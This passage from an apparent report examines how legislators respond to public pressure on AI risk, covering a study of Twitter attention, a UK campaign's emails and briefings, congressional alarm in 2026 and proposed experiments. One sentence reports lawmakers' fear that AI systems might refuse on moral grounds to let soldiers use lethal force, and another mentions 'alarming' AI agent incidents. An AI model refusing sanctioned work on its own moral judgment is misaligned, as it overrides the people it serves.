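Like the amended Idaho bill, the ControlAI statement accuses no company and leaves the details of regulation open, which may help explain why it attracted lawmakers from several parties. García Martínez noticed little difference between parties in her meetings and thought a lawmaker's background and seniority mattered more. A detailed licensing bill might make party differences more visible.

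### Do legislators follow the public?

The indirect route requires legislators to notice what the public feels and act on it. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested the first step for AI using Twitter posts from 2017 to 2019, about 4.9 million by the public and 1,477 by members of Congress. He sorted the posts by whether they discussed innovation, ethics or international competition, and examined whether changes in public attention came before changes in congressional attention.

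A simple version of the model he used looks like this:

Congress's posts now = a + b × Congress's earlier posts + c × the public's earlier posts + error

If c is clearly above zero, public posts help predict what Congress will post next, even after accounting for Congress's own earlier posts. Schiff found this link for AI in general and for its economic aspects, but not for its ethical aspects. Public worry about bias or surveillance didn't seem to draw Congress's attention to those subjects.

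The public's posts can predict Congress's posts without influencing them. Suppose a car company announces a breakthrough in self-driving vehicles. Thousands of people post about it within the hour, and congressional offices post two days later, after checking with their staff. The public's posts would predict Congress's even if nobody in Congress had read them. Schiff warns that his methods give only limited evidence of causation.

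One possible reason Schiff found no link for ethics is that members of Congress were already giving it more attention than the public did. Ethics appeared in about 5% of the public's posts and 28% of Congress's. Schiff measured the topics of posts but not the emotions in them. An angry post about job losses and a cheerful one about new products could both count as posts about innovation, so we can't tell from the study whether Congress responds more to an angry public or a frightened one.

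Legislators' attention to AI does not necessarily lead to legislation. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reported that members of both parties were keeping AI near the top of their agenda that autumn, although a safety law seemed very unlikely to pass before the November election.

ControlAI's campaign in the United Kingdom gives a rough idea of what public pressure on individual politicians achieves. Its supporters sent politicians more than 10,000 emails. lgonza estimates that these emails alone produced 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. If a message persuaded 2% of its readers to write, it would need 50,000 to 100,000 readers to gain one lawmaker's signature. The briefings gained about one signature for every two meetings.

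That comparison may understate the effect of the emails, which could also have made lawmakers more willing to accept a meeting. García Martínez says that the emails made the problem more prominent. She also found that lawmakers engaged more readily with a subject when polls and press coverage showed that voters cared about it. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, counts more than 160,000 messages from constituents to lawmakers in Britain and the United States during the months when the group was holding its briefings. Because the two efforts overlapped, nobody can tell how many lawmakers would have signed without the emails.

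Winett and colleagues recommend the indirect route, through constituents, for subjects on which legislators have made up their minds. Constituents who find a story persuasive can give their representative political permission to change position. But Hatz and colleagues cite research showing that, on divisive issues, people tend to adopt the views of politicians in their own party. The polls on AI that legislators consult may therefore partly reflect what party leaders have recently said.

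### Alarm in Congress

Some American legislators were openly anxious about AI before the incidents of summer 2026. At a House roundtable in April, Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction", according to Carrier Management (2026). Others at the meeting had more specific worries. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) mentions federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data, AI-made pornography of real people, and AI systems that might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers use lethal force. This last fear, that AI will be too restrained, could lead a legislator to oppose some safety rules.

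In September, two Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) describes calls for action from members of both parties, including Republican Anna Paulina Luna, who requested a special session of the House. President Trump said he had no such concerns. Legislators may have reacted to the warnings, to earlier hacking incidents, or, with an election two months away, to the alarm of voters who had seen the same news.

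Supporting a policy can also lead legislators to express alarm. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called the behaviour of AI agents "alarming" and a "warning shot". They had sponsored their laws before the incidents involving these agents, so alarm at the incidents can't be why they supported regulation. The alarm may have made them want stricter laws, or the incidents may have given them a chance to argue for laws they already wanted.

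Some of the policies legislators proposed differ from those that frightened members of the public might choose. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a bill that would let regulators slow, restrict, suspend or shut down a dangerous system, depending on the threat. The bill is more limited than a pause on all development, and it would also require companies to report incidents and keep records that investigators could use. It could therefore appeal both to legislators who want protection and to those who want to know which company was at fault.

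### Separating the two routes

None of these studies tested whether making legislators afraid or angry about AI changes which policies they support, or whether a message's effect on voters' feelings goes on to influence their representatives' decisions.

ControlAI, a campaign group, could improve on this without much extra work. It contacts lawmakers over many months, so it could choose at random whom to invite first, then compare signature rates between lawmakers it had invited and those still waiting. It could also open half the briefings with the danger of extinction and half with a company that ignored its own engineers, then make the same request in both. With 140 meetings, however, only a difference of more than 20 percentage points in signature rates would be easy to detect.

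Testing the indirect route would take more people but no meetings. Groups that help supporters write to their representatives usually offer a template. They could randomly assign each district a template that expresses fear, anger at AI companies or neither emotion, with the same request in all three. Researchers could then record which representatives replied, met the writers or sponsored a bill.

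If all 7,300 state legislators were included and 5% of those who received the neutral letters acted, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a rise to about 7% in either of the other groups. Legislators talk to each other, so a letter to one could influence another who received a different version. Assigning each state a single version would reduce that problem, but with only 50 states the results would be much less precise.
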